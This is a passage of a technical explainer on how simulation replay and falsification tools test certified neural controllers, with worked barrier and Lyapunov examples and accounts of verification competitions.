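# Falsification and simulation replay as checks on certified neural controllers

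## What does a certified neural controller promise, and why test it again?

A neural controller is a neural network that steers a physical system. It reads the system's state, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and returns a command, such as a torque. Engineers train these networks by reinforcement learning or by imitating an existing controller, and the networks often perform very well in trials. But trials can't guarantee how a controller will behave, and people want guarantees for cars, aircraft and spacecraft. Control theory provides them through certificates. A certificate is a function, or a family of sets, that must meet stated conditions. If the conditions hold everywhere the theory requires, the system provably stays safe or settles at its target. A controller counts as certified once a verifier, a program that checks these conditions, has accepted the certificate.

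A verifier can accept a false certificate. The mistake may be in the verifier's code, the model of the physical system or the list of conditions, and rereading the proof will not always reveal it. Running the system is another way to look for it.

### The closed loop and its disturbances

The plant is the physical system being controlled, or a mathematical model of it. The plant and its controller together form the closed loop. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, write the plant as ẋ = f(x, u), where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change and u the command. Adding a controller u = π(x) gives ẋ = f(x, π(x)), so the state alone determines its rate of change. The certificates discussed here are statements about the closed loop, so changing either the plant or the controller can make them false.

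Wind, friction or faulty actuators can also disturb the loop. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) separates random disturbances from those that an adversary may select. A disturbance bound treats the disturbance w as adversarial. It limits the size of w at every moment, and the certificate must hold for every sequence of values within that limit, however unlikely. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes a typical case from a yearly competition for verification tools. A network with 500 hidden neurons drives a model car whose acceleration may be off by up to 0.0001 in either direction. The network reads the state every 0.2 seconds and keeps its command constant in between, which engineers call sample-and-hold.

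A far smaller loop is enough to show how certificates go wrong:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), with |w(t)| ≤ 0.1 and x(0) = 0.

One can read it as a plant x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1u(t) + w(t) with the controller u = −x and the unsafe set |x| ≥ 0.9. The linear controller stands in for a trained network so that a reader can check every number by hand. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses the same loop in two dimensions, without the disturbance, as a worked example.

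How far can x go? Suppose the disturbance pushes upward with full force at every step. Then

x(t) = 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(t−1)) = 1 − 0.9^t,

which climbs towards 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 without ever arriving. No other allowed sequence gets further from zero by step t, because each push contributes at most 0.1 times its weight in the sum. The true limit is therefore 1. Under the constant push the state passes 0.8 at step 16, where x is about 0.815, and enters the unsafe set at step 22, where x is about 0.901. The loop is unsafe, and any certificate of its safety must be false.

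### Three kinds of certificate

A barrier certificate is a function B whose sign separates the states a run can reach from the unsafe ones. For a loop that moves in steps, the conditions are:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
3. Whenever B(x) ≤ 0, the next state x⁺ also has B(x⁺) ≤ 0, for every disturbance within the bound.

The proof is by induction. B starts each run at zero or below, no step can raise it above zero, and it is above zero at every unsafe state. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule with the sign of B reversed and for loops without disturbances, where the last clause of condition 3 drops out.

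Take B(x) = x² − 0.64 for the small loop. It is zero at |x| = 0.8, so it claims that |x| never exceeds 0.8, which leaves a comfortable margin before the unsafe set. Condition 1 holds because B(0) = −0.64, and condition 2 holds because B is at least 0.17 on the unsafe set. Condition 3 fails because a push of 0.1 from x = 0.8 leads to 0.82, where B is 0.0324. It fails only in two thin strips, where |x| is between about 0.778 and 0.8, and only when the push is outward and nearly full.

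Some authors require more than condition 3. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims to relax the conventional version, in which B may not increase at any step. That rule would reject even B = x² − 1, which correctly bounds the small loop by 1, because a push at x = 0 raises B from −1 to −0.99. A certificate's conditions are sufficient for safety but often stricter than necessary.

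A Lyapunov function V certifies stability, meaning that runs settle at a target state, here taken to be 0. One can think of V as a kind of energy that drains away. The target must be a resting point of the loop, V must be continuous, and there must be a level c for which the set of all states with V(x) ≤ c satisfies the following:

1. V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state in the set.
2. V(x⁺) < V(x) at every state in the set except the target. In continuous time, the rate of change of V along the loop is negative there.
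3. The set is closed and bounded, contains all the starting states and lies wholly inside the region that the verifier has checked.

Every run that starts in such a set, called a sublevel set, stays in it and converges to the target. V(x) = x² works for the small loop without the disturbance, since each step multiplies V by 0.81. No function works once the disturbance is added, because a push moves the state off the target even after it has arrived. One could then certify at most that runs end up near the target.

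The third kind of certificate is a reachable tube, a computed family of sets R₀, R₁, R₂, ..., one for each interval of time. For every starting state, every allowed disturbance sequence and every moment t in the k-th interval, including moments between two readings of the controller, x(t) must lie in R_k. If none of these sets touches the unsafe set, the loop is safe for the period the tube covers. For the small loop, the exact set after t steps is the interval from −(1 − 0.9^t) to 1 − 0.9^t, and a correct tube must contain this interval but may be wider. For networks, tools usually cannot compute the exact sets, so they compute larger ones. A tube also covers only a limited period, five seconds in the competition's cruise-control problem, whereas the barrier conditions cover all future time.

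### Learner and verifier

Finding a suitable B or V by hand takes luck, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as B or V. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2020) does this for barrier certificates with a loop between two programs, a learner and a verifier. The learner picks a finite set of sample states and trains a network until it meets, or nearly meets, the conditions at those states. The verifier then searches the whole continuous state space for a state where a condition fails. If it finds one, that counterexample is added to the samples and training resumes. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no counterexample exists or when time runs out. In *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023), the learner trains the controller and its certificate together.

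Only the verifier has to be correct, so a learner can propose certificates by guessing. Cao and colleagues use a large language model to propose them. Their system first screens each proposal on thousands of sampled states, but they note that passing this screen "provides no guarantee". In the small loop, for example, about one in 720 of the pairs (x, w) with |x| ≤ 0.8 and |w| ≤ 0.1 breaks condition 3, so a learner that tried 300 random pairs would miss the fault about two times in three. A verifier instead uses a solver to determine whether any x and w satisfy B(x) ≤ 0, |w| ≤ 0.1 and B(0.9x + w) > 0. A correct solver will find such a pair, for instance x = 0.8 and w = 0.1, and the verifier will reject B.

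### How a false certificate gets through

The solver may be wrong. Peruffo and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the solver never misses an existing counterexample. Some other methods solve for the certificate in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, where rounding can make a slightly violated inequality appear satisfied. Tools also relax the conditions to make checking easier, by allowing a small numerical tolerance or excluding a small ball around the target. Cao and colleagues took 19 certificates that other tools had accepted under their own criteria and rechecked them without such allowances. Eleven passed, four were inconclusive and four failed. The eight that did not pass remain unproved, but the recheck does not show that any of them is false.

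A sound verifier can also prove a true statement about the wrong system. If someone had entered the small loop's disturbance bound as 0.08, B(x) = x² − 0.64 would have been a valid certificate, because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.08 = 0.8. The competition's neural controller for a single pendulum must bring the angle into a given range within half a second and hold it there for another half second. Three tools proved that it does so under sample-and-hold. A fourth, immrax, can only treat the network as responding continuously, and Sasaki and colleagues show a run of that loop that reaches the range too late. Both verdicts can be correct because they concern different closed loops, so a certificate for one loop does not cover the other.

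The treatment of disturbances can also narrow the model, though less visibly. For the model car, the tool JuliaReach represented the acceleration error as an unknown constant, which leaves out errors that change during the drive. Whether this omission matters depends on the loop. In the small loop, a constant push is the worst case. If 0.9 becomes −0.9, however, a constant push never moves the state beyond 0.1, while a push that changes sign at every step drives it towards a distance of 1.

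A missing condition is harder to spot, because the remaining conditions may all be true. The continuous-time rule in the paper by Peruffo and colleagues requires the rate of change of B to be zero or negative wherever B = 0. Suppose a state starts at −1 and moves steadily to the right, with ẋ = 1, everything from 1 upward is unsafe, and B(x) = x³. B is negative at the start and positive on the unsafe set, and its rate of change at x = 0 is 3x² = 0, which the rule permits. The state still crosses zero and reaches the unsafe set two time units after it starts. Cao and colleagues rule out this case by requiring a strict inequality at the boundary and a nonzero slope of B there.

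Yang and colleagues found a gap of this sort in earlier work on Lyapunov functions. Several teams had checked that V falls throughout a box and had then certified the part of the box where V lies below its smallest value on the edge. But a loop that moves in discrete steps can jump from the certified part to a point outside the box where V is low but nobody has checked that it keeps falling. Yang and colleagues therefore add the condition that the next state must stay in the box.

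### What a run can settle

A run is one concrete trajectory, determined by a starting state and a disturbance sequence. A simulator computes it from the plant model and the controller. It does not use the solver or the list of conditions, so a solver bug or a missing condition cannot hide a violation in the run. An error in the plant model can hide one if the simulator uses the same model as the certification.

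The certificate covers every starting state, every allowed disturbance sequence and every moment, so a single counterexample refutes it. If sixteen pushes of 0.1 take the small loop past 0.8, the certificate is false, however the verifier came to accept it. A valid counterexample must start in the permitted set, keep its disturbances within the bound and follow the true dynamics of the loop. A run with w = 0.12 would not count, because it exceeds the disturbance bound. In continuous time, a simulation only approximates the true solution. The tool CORA therefore takes any violating run it has simulated and verifies it again with guaranteed bounds, and JuliaReach uses validated simulation, which encloses the true solution between such bounds.

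Refuting a controller can take very little computing time. In the competition's double-pendulum problem, JuliaReach refuted one controller in 0.4 seconds by starting from the highest permitted value of every variable. JuliaReach needed nearly 14 minutes to prove that another controller met a different requirement on the same pendulum. Falsification tools search deliberately for runs that violate a requirement, rather than relying on chance. Finding a state where a condition of the certificate fails is a weaker result, because it invalidates the proof but the loop may still be safe.

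Runs without a violation do not prove that a certificate is true. In the small loop, every run of 15 steps or fewer stays below 0.8 whatever the disturbance does, so even a million of them would not expose the false certificate. Longer runs can miss the violation too. If the disturbance alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, the state never goes beyond 0.1, however long the run. There is a continuum of possible disturbance sequences, so any finite set of runs leaves infinitely many untried. However many runs pass, they prove nothing about the untried sequences without a further argument about what happens between the tested ones.

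In the competition's spacecraft-docking problem, a network must keep an approaching spacecraft under a speed limit for 40 seconds. It appears to do so in simulation, but the sets that CORA computes grow too large to be useful, and JuliaReach can prove the property only when the range of starting velocities is halved. For the full range, Sasaki and colleagues report neither a violating run nor a proof.

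## How is a certificate replayed against a run, and what does a failed check prove?

A replay checks a certificate's inequalities along a single run. The check is simple to compute, but a failure is harder to interpret because it could have three causes. The control loop may be unsafe, the loop may be safe but its proof wrong, or the simulation could be wrong.

### The replay procedures

For a barrier certificate of a loop that moves in steps, the procedure is:

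```
REPLAY-BARRIER (B, states x[0..T], disturbances w[0..T-1])
  if x[0] is not a permitted start, or some w[t] exceeds its bound:
      discard the run
  if B(x[0]) > 0:
      report "condition 1 false at x[0]"
  for t = 0 to T:
      if x[t] is unsafe:
          report "unsafe at step t"
          if B(x[t]) <= 0: report "condition 2 false at x[t]"
      if t < T and B(x[t]) <= 0 and B(x[t+1]) > 0:
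          report "condition 3 false at x[t], w[t]"
```

The test for unsafe states does not use B, so it still works when the list of conditions has a gap. In the earlier example with B(x) = x³, every condition on the faulty list is true along the run, and only this test catches the problem. The three conditions for loops that move in steps have no such gap, so if the program reports an unsafe state but no failed condition, the program has a bug.

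With a constant push of 0.1, the small loop x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t) and its false certificate B(x) = x² − 0.64 give:

| Step | x | B(x) | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.794 | −0.009 | none |
| 16 | 0.815 | 0.024 | condition 3 false at x(15) |
| 22 | 0.9015 | 0.173 | unsafe |

For a Lyapunov function V with its level c, the procedure is:

```
REPLAY-LYAPUNOV (V, level c, states x[0..T])
  if V(x[0]) > c: discard the run
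  for t = 0 to T-1, stopping at the first report:
      if x[t] is not the target and V(x[t+1]) >= V(x[t]):
          report "no decrease at x[t]"
      if V(x[t+1]) > c, or x[t+1] is outside the verified region:
          report "run leaves the claimed set at step t+1"
```

The test for the verified region catches the case that Yang and colleagues found, where a run jumps out of the checked box to a place where V happens to be low. A replay cannot show that a run converges. A run that is still far from the target after T steps does not violate the certificate, because a Lyapunov function does not limit how long convergence takes. If the certificate also states a convergence rate, a replay can check whether the run approaches the target fast enough. For example, without the disturbance, each step of the small loop multiplies V = x² by 0.81, so a run that starts at 0.8 must be within 0.098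 of the target after 20 steps.

For a reachable tube, the replay compares each recorded state with the set for its own time interval:

```
REPLAY-TUBE (sets R[0], R[1], ..., recorded pairs (t, x(t)))
  for each recorded pair, and every k whose interval contains t:
      if x(t) is not in R[k]: report "outside the tube at time t"
```

A time on the boundary between two intervals belongs to both, so the state at that time must lie in both sets. Checking each state against the set for its own time makes the test much stricter. Suppose someone computes an exact tube for the small loop but mistakenly enters the disturbance bound as 0.08. The set for step t then runs from −0.8(1 − 0.9^t) to 0.8(1 − 0.9^t). The first push of 0.1 takes the state to 0.1, but the set for step 1 ends at 0.08, so the replay refutes the tube at step 1. A program that only checked whether the state lay somewhere in the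 tube would not detect the error until step 16, when x passes 0.8.

### Certificates that allow B to rise

The procedure has to match the certificate. Wooding and colleagues build k-inductive barrier certificates, which let B rise for a few steps. They fix a number of steps k and an allowance ε, and require the following:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
2. B(x) > (k − 1)ε at every unsafe state.
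3. From any state with B(x) ≤ (k − 1)ε, one step raises B by at most ε.
4. From any state with B(x) ≤ 0, k steps leave B no higher than it was.

B starts a run at zero or below. It can rise by at most ε per step, and after every k steps it is no higher than it was before them. B therefore never exceeds (k − 1)ε, and the run never becomes unsafe.

Let k = 2 and ε = 0.1, and suppose that B takes the values −0.05, 0.03 and −0.06 along a run. REPLAY-BARRIER reports a failure at the first step, where B crosses zero. But the rise is only 0.08 and B is lower after two steps than at the start, so the run agrees with the certificate. The correct replay keeps the test for unsafe states, raises the level in condition 2 to (k − 1)ε and replaces the test of condition 3 with two others:

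```
  if B(x[t]) <= (k-1)ε and B(x[t+1]) > B(x[t]) + ε:
      report "rise too large at x[t]"
  if B(x[t]) <= 0 and B(x[t+k]) > B(x[t]):
      report "net rise over k steps from x[t]"
```

The second test looks k steps ahead, so it cannot cover the last k states of a run.

Such false alarms can occur with real certificates. Wooding and colleagues trained a certificate with k = 2 and ε = 0.1 for a two-dimensional system and verified it with the solver dReal. They then used dReal to check whether the same B also met the conventional rule that B never increases, and it found a counterexample near (0.639, −2), a permitted starting state. A replay that applied the conventional rule could therefore reject this certificate on its first step.

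The same example shows that a replay needs precise inputs. The paper prints the formula for B with coefficients rounded to two decimals. That formula gives about −0.201 at (0.639, −2), −0.198 one step later and −0.196 after two steps. The certificate allows the first rise but requires B to return to −0.201 or lower after the second step, so the printed formula violates the condition. However, rounding errors of up to 0.005 in each coefficient can shift the two-step change by about 0.01, twice the apparent rise. A replay with the unrounded weights is needed to determine whether the failure is real.

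### Condition violations and behaviour violations

The failures at steps 16 and 22 of the small loop prove different things. At step 16 the run leaves the set that B was supposed to confine it to. This condition violation shows that the proof is wrong, and so is its claim that |x| stays within 0.8, but a state of 0.815 is still outside the unsafe set. At step 22 the run enters the unsafe set. This behaviour violation refutes B and every other possible safety certificate for this loop.

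Now suppose the unsafe set begins at |x| = 1.2 instead of 0.9. The loop is safe, because x never reaches 1. Condition 3 does not mention the unsafe set, so the replay still fails at step 16 and shows that the certificate is false, even though the loop is safe.

The certificate B(x) = x² − 1 correctly bounds the loop by 1 and proves it safe, because B is at least 0.44 on the new unsafe set. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) states the general result for its own family of K-inductive barrier functions, which includes the classical kind (K = 1). A system is robustly safe, meaning safe under every allowed disturbance, if and only if it has such a function. A safe loop therefore always has a valid certificate, though it may be impossible to find.

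After a condition violation, an engineer can keep the controller and train a new certificate. A new certificate won't fix a behaviour violation, so the engineer has to change the controller or narrow the range of starting states or disturbances that the guarantee covers.

A certificate condition can fail at states that no run from the permitted start reaches. Suppose the unsafe set is still |x| ≥ 1.2 and a trained B is positive everywhere on it. B is zero or below for |x| ≤ 1, as it should be, but also on a stray patch between x = 1.15 and x = 1.18. A push of 0.1 from 1.15 leads to 1.135, where B is positive, so condition 3 is false and a verifier will rightly reject B. Replaying complete runs will not reveal the fault, because every run from the permitted start stays below 1 and never reaches the patch. Finding it requires simulating a single step from arbitrary states where B ≤ 0. A failure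 found this way refutes the proof, but it does not show whether runs from the permitted start are safe.

### Lyapunov functions that fail in small regions

A failed stability check can also be harmless, because a Lyapunov function can violate its decrease condition at some states while every run still ends up near the target. Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018), in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*, prove conditions under which this happens for continuous loops without disturbances. They consider the region between two levels of V, c₁ and c₂, which surrounds the target without containing it. Over most of this region, V must fall at a rate greater than aV for some fixed a > 0. In the rest, called the bad set, V may fall more slowly or rise.

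The theorem needs three further assumptions. Each connected piece of the bad set must have a volume below a threshold that depends on the loop. The state must never stand still in the region. The maximum rate at which V rises in the region must be less than a × c₁. If these hold, V stays below c₂ in every run that starts with V slightly below c₂, and eventually V stays no more than slightly above c₁.

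The proof is geometric. The rate of change of V cannot jump from one state to the next, so wherever V rises, a ball of a certain radius around that state also lies in the bad set. As the run moves on, the ball sweeps out a tube, which must also fit in the bad set. A small bad set can contain only a short tube, so the state, which keeps moving, soon leaves the set. V falls more on the way in and out than it rises in between. If the state could stand still, the proof would fail, because a run could stay forever at a single resting point in the bad set, however small the set was.

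The paper's example is a closed-loop system in the plane whose state spirals towards the origin, with V equal to the squared distance from the origin. V falls at the rate 2V everywhere except in a disc of radius 0.01 around the point (0.8, 0). In the disc the inward pull weakens, and at the centre it becomes a slight outward push. The disc's area is about 0.00031, which is below the theorem's limit of slightly under 0.0004, so runs come within about 0.704 of the origin. The disc lies outside that distance, so V falls normally from there and the runs converge to the origin.

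A verifier would correctly reject this V, because V rises at some states. A replay would almost certainly pass it, because V rises only within about 0.0001 of the centre of the disc. The state moves at roughly 1.6 units per second there, so it crosses this region in about a ten-thousandth of a second, and V gains less than two millionths. If the replay compared V every 0.01 seconds, each value would be lower than the last. In this case, the run is a better guide to how the loop behaves than the verifier's rejection.

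Liu and colleagues also suggest using their theorem in testing. Randomly sampling states can give an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on how much of the region breaks the decrease condition. If that limit is below the threshold and the other assumptions hold, the theorem allows a conclusion about all runs to be drawn from the sampled states. They describe their threshold as rather conservative, so many harmless failures will exceed it.

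A failed check can't be dismissed just because the condition is false on only a small set. In the small loop, condition 3 is false for only about one in 720 pairs of state and disturbance, but a constant disturbance still drives the state out of the certified set. The states where the condition can fail lie in strips along the edge of that set, where a run must cross to leave it, and the disturbance can keep pushing until the state gets there.

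### Errors in the simulation

A failed check may also come from simulator error. In discrete time, the simulator only does arithmetic. In continuous time, it also approximates the solution of a differential equation, with an error that depends on the step size.

The loop ẋ₁ = −0.01x₁ + x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ − 0.01x₂ spirals slowly into the origin. V = x₁² + x₂² is a valid Lyapunov function for it and falls by 0.2% every 0.1 seconds. The simplest solver, the forward Euler method, computes the next state by adding the rate of change times the step size. With a step of 0.1 seconds, this multiplies V by 0.999² + 0.1², or about 1.008, so the simulated run spirals outwards and the check fails at every step even though the certificate is valid. With a step of 0.01 seconds, the simulated V correctly falls.

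Solvers can also err in the opposite direction. The backward Euler method, which uses the rate of change at the end of the step, damps the motion. If the loop above had +0.01 in place of −0.01, it would spiral outwards, but backward Euler with a step of 0.1 seconds would show it spiralling in. Repeating a run with a smaller step takes little effort and can expose both errors. If the result changes, the first run was unreliable, while an unchanged result makes the run more credible but does not prove it correct.

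What a failed check proves also depends on which equations define the plant. Sasaki and colleagues obtain the discrete-time versions of their competition problems by applying forward Euler to the continuous ones. In those versions the Euler step is the plant by definition, so it has no approximation error. A violation found in the discrete version may not occur in the continuous one.

A simulator usually records the state only at certain moments, and a run can enter the unsafe set and leave again between two of them. If the state never moves faster than L and the simulator records it every h seconds, the state is never more than Lh/2 from the nearest recorded point. So if every recorded point is at least that far from the unsafe set, the run also stays out of it between recordings, apart from solver error. Without a speed limit or something similar, safe recorded points don't rule out a violation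 between them. The controller's command can also jump each time it reads the state. A solver step that spans such a jump mixes the old command with the new one, so the solver should stop and restart there.

Rounding matters when a run comes very close to a limit. Under the constant push, the small loop lies on the edge of its exact tube at every step. Computers store numbers such as 0.1 and 0.9 only approximately, to about 16 digits, so the simulated state can land just outside the tube even when the tube is correct. The Lyapunov test has a similar problem near the target, where V becomes so small that two successive values round to the same number and the decrease seems to stop.

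The usual remedy is a tolerance, such as reporting a failure only when B exceeds some small positive number. The tolerance should be larger than the possible numerical error but not so large that it hides real violations. It should also work in opposite directions for the two tools. When numerical error could change the result, the verifier should not accept the certificate, and the replay should not count the run as a counterexample. Such cases remain undecided until someone computes them more precisely. The violation at step 16 of the small loop is clear, because the state exceeds 0.8 by nearly 0.015, which is many billions of times the rounding error.

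### Confirming a violation with guaranteed bounds

Validated simulation, which computes guaranteed bounds on the true solution, starts from a single state or a tiny box around it. Each time the controller reads the state, the program computes a set that contains every command the network could give for the states in the box. Between readings, it computes a set that contains every solution of the plant's equations under those commands. JuliaReach does this with Taylor models, each a polynomial plus an interval wide enough to cover everything the polynomial leaves out, including rounding errors.

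To prove a violation, a tool encloses one run and shows that at some moment the whole enclosure lies in the unsafe set. A safety proof instead requires that the enclosures never touch the unsafe set. If an enclosure only partly overlaps the unsafe set, the true state may be safe or unsafe, so the tool has to compute a tighter enclosure or report that the result is inconclusive.

CORA also uses sets to confirm the violations it finds in simulation because, as its developers put it, "simulations are not sound". If its random runs show no violation, it tries to prove the requirement. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) describe the same practice in the previous year's competition, along with JuliaReach's use of validated simulation.

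Confirming a violation takes little computation because the tool has to follow only one run, and only until the violation occurs. In the double-pendulum problem, all angles and angular speeds start between 1.0 and 1.3, and the controller that fails must keep them between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. For the quick refutation described earlier, JuliaReach started every variable at 1.3 and needed at most 18 control periods of 0.02 seconds each. An error tolerance of 0.01 was enough. To prove the other controller correct, JuliaReach needed a tolerance of one billionth and had to split the starting states into 72 boxes.

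CROWN-Reach, another tool in the competition, refuted the same controller from the same starting point by running a simulation. The set-based results of CORA and JuliaReach agree, so ordinary simulation gave the right answer here. Simulation is likely to be right whenever a run goes far beyond the limit, but a run that only just crosses it needs an enclosure to confirm the violation.

The airplane problem contains both situations. The controller must keep three angles and the sideways position between −1 and 1 for two seconds. The angles may start anywhere from 0 to 1, and the position starts at 0. JuliaReach again began at the highest permitted value of every variable, which puts all three angles exactly on their limit. If an angle had seemed to exceed 1 in the first moments, that could easily have been a numerical error. JuliaReach proved a violation in the position, which moved from 0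 to beyond 1 within seven control periods of 0.1 seconds each.

Publishing the violating run lets others check the verdict. In the 2026 report, the results table lists the controller for the attitude-control problem, which involves a rotating rigid body, as refuted by immrax. But the text beside the plot describes the controller as verified by immrax, and the plot shows a reachable set. A published violating run could have settled which result was wrong.

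### Disputed counterexamples

The same yearly competition has a separate category for falsification tools, and since 2021 its organisers have checked the counterexamples that teams submit. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Each team runs its tool on its own machines and submits the input signals that it believes violate a requirement. A validation program then checks that each input stays within its permitted range, that the verdict is correct and that the reported robustness value agrees with the verdict. This procedure replays runs against a requirement instead of a certificate, and it has led to disputes that would also arise with certificates.

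One dispute concerned a controller for the mixture of air and fuel in a car engine. In the controller's normal mode, the throttle angle must stay below 61.2 degrees. The tool ARIsTEO reported violations in all ten of its trials for one requirement, and the validator confirmed seven. It rejected some inputs because the throttle angle was exactly 61.2 degrees. The original values were slightly lower, but the export rounded them up because the file format allowed only a few digits, to limit file size. Khandait and colleagues conclude that the team and the validator were both correct, because the tool had found a permitted input but the exported file contained a forbidden one.

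Another came from two readings of the same requirement. The falsification tool FalCAuN checks signals only at separate points in time, whereas the validator uses the standard reading, which also covers the time between those points. Suppose the gap between two cars must exceed 8 metres at some moment in the next two seconds. If the gap is 7.9 metres at each point FalCAuN checks but briefly reaches 8.3 in between, FalCAuN reports a false violation. When a requirement is that something must always hold, checking only separate points can miss a violation but cannot create a false one. FalCAuN can take account of the highest and lowest values between its points, which solves the problem for simple requirements but not for those that nest one time condition inside another. The dispute that Khandait and colleagues name involves a nested requirement: at every moment in the first 65 seconds, a five-second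 stretch with a gap of at least 8 must begin within the next 30 seconds.

In a third case, the validator itself may have been wrong. The problem involved a neural controller that must bring a magnet close to each new target height within a set time. The validator classified several runs submitted by ARIsTEO and a related tool, ATheNA, as meeting this requirement, but manual inspection found that they violated it. The validator's developer was not taking part that year and the organisers had no time to debug the program, so they accepted the tools' results without finding the cause. The manual inspection is good evidence that those runs were violations, but a validator that wrongly rejects violations in one problem may also do so in others, where nobody has inspected the runs by hand.

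Some disagreements have no published explanation. Part-X, a search method that also estimates how common violations are, reported ten violations for each of two requirements on the fuel controller, and the validator confirmed none of them. Rounding is an obvious possible cause because both requirements include the 61.2-degree limit, but Khandait and colleagues do not say whether it was the cause.

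A year later, Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) repeat the accounts of the throttle and of how FalCAuN interprets time in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*. They still list the magnet results as unconfirmed, but they no longer give the explanation about manual inspection, and the results tables show a dash instead of the number of confirmed violations for the two tools. The unexplained Part-X results also reappear, because the Part-X team submitted nothing new. The 2025 edition named only an F-16 flight controller as a model that the validator could not handle. The 2026 edition adds five synthetic models, although the organisers had reported extending the validator to them the year before. Khandait and colleagues still plan to investigate the discrepancies and look for bugs in the validator, which they had no time to do in 2026.

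Many of these disputes would be prevented by two precautions. The first is to store the starting state, inputs and network weights at full precision, along with the solver settings and the exact interpretation of the requirement. The second is to move the violating input slightly inside its permitted range and run the simulation again. If a throttle limited to 61.1 degrees still produces the violation, rounding at 61.2 no longer matters. In the small loop, the violation remains when the constant push is reduced from 0.1 to 0.099. The state still leaves the certified set at step 16, at about 0.807, and enters the original unsafe set at step 23, one step later than before.

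## How do falsification tools search for a violation?

A replay can expose a false certificate only if someone supplies a run that violates it. In the small loop x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), the worst case is obviously a constant push, but nobody can find the worst case for a trained network just by inspecting its weights, so falsification tools search for it. Some tools search over whole runs, where each candidate is a starting state with a complete disturbance sequence, and these can find behaviour violations. Others search over single steps, where each candidate is one state and one disturbance value, and these can find places where a condition of the certificate is false, whether or not any run reaches them.

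Single steps are far easier to search. The false certificate B(x) = x² − 0.64 implies that no step leads from |x| ≤ 0.8 to a state beyond 0.8. The candidates (x, w) fill a rectangle 1.6 wide and 0.2 high, with an area of 0.32. A step breaks the rule when x and w have the same sign and 0.9|x| + |w| exceeds 0.8. Where both are positive, these steps form a small right-angled triangle in the corner of the rectangle:

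- Along the edge x = 0.8, w must exceed 0.8 − 0.72 = 0.08, so this side is 0.02 long.
- Along the edge w = 0.1, x must exceed 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.7778, so this side is about 0.0222 long.

The triangle's area is half the product of its two perpendicular sides, about 0.000222. An equal triangle lies in the opposite corner, where both values are negative. Together they cover 0.000444 of the total area of 0.32, or one part in 720. Uniform random sampling therefore needs 720 tries on average to get a hit, and about 2,150 for a 95% chance of at least one.

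A search over runs has to find many disturbance values that together cause a violation. The state needs at least 16 steps to get from 0 past 0.8, and in a 16-step run every disturbance must push in the same direction, most of them at close to full strength. Random sequences almost never do this, so the tools need a score that measures how close a safe run came to a violation.

### Scoring a run

Most falsification tools take their requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time. Its formulas combine inequalities using "and", "or", "not" and time operators such as "always" and "eventually". The safety requirement for the first 22 steps of the small loop is "always, from step 0 to step 22, |x| < 0.9".

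Each formula also has a robustness value, which is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. A value of exactly zero leaves the question open. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard rules, which build the value up from the parts of the formula:

| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
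| h(x) ≥ 0 at one moment | h(x) at that moment |
| not P | minus the value of P |
| P and Q | the smaller of the two values |
| P or Q | the larger of the two values |
| always P, from a to b | the smallest value of P between a and b |
| eventually P, from a to b | the largest value of P between a and b |

For the small loop, the robustness value is the smallest value of 0.9 − |x(t)| over the 22 steps. If the disturbance alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, |x| peaks at 0.1 and the robustness value is 0.8. A constant push of 0.05 takes x to about 0.451, which gives 0.449. A constant push of 0.1 takes x to 0.9015, which gives −0.0015, a violation. A test that returned only "safe" or "unsafe" would give the same result for the alternating pushes and the constant push of 0.05. The robustness value shows that the constant push comes closer to a violation, which makes it a better starting point for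 further search.

The same method can score a certificate. The value of the requirement "always B(x) ≤ 0" is the smallest −B(x(t)) along the run. Under the full constant push, this value becomes negative at step 16, six steps before the state becomes unsafe. A violation of the certificate's claim is therefore easier to find than an entry into the unsafe set. If the unsafe set started at 1.2, the tool could find only a violation of the certificate's claim.

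### The search loop

With a score available, falsification becomes a minimisation problem:

```
FALSIFY (requirement, input ranges, budget N)
  choose a few control points for each input signal
  repeat N times:
      propose values for the control points
      interpolate them into complete input signals
      simulate the system with these inputs
      r = robustness value of the run
      if r < 0: return the inputs as a counterexample
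      pass the values and r to the optimiser
  report "no violation found"
```

The control points are needed because a continuous-time signal has infinitely many values and an optimiser can only handle a finite list. The optimiser therefore cannot find violations that require a more complicated signal than the control points can describe.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues illustrate the loop with a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Seven control points set the throttle over 50 seconds and three set the brake, so each candidate is a list of ten numbers. With the brake off, full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 in the first 20 seconds and a robustness value of 0.42. Full throttle at all seven points gives 120.2 and a robustness value of −0.21, so that candidate is a counterexample.

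This requirement is also part of the yearly falsification competition. Each team runs its tool ten times on each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. Khandait and colleagues compare the tools with uniform random sampling, which doesn't use a score. Random sampling didn't find a violation in any of its ten trials, even though simply holding the throttle down produces one.

### How tools propose the next input

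The robustness value is hard to minimise. It is computed by repeatedly taking minimums and maximums, which gives it sharp corners, and it can have many local minima. Simulators also often provide no derivatives. Most tools therefore use methods that need only the robustness values.

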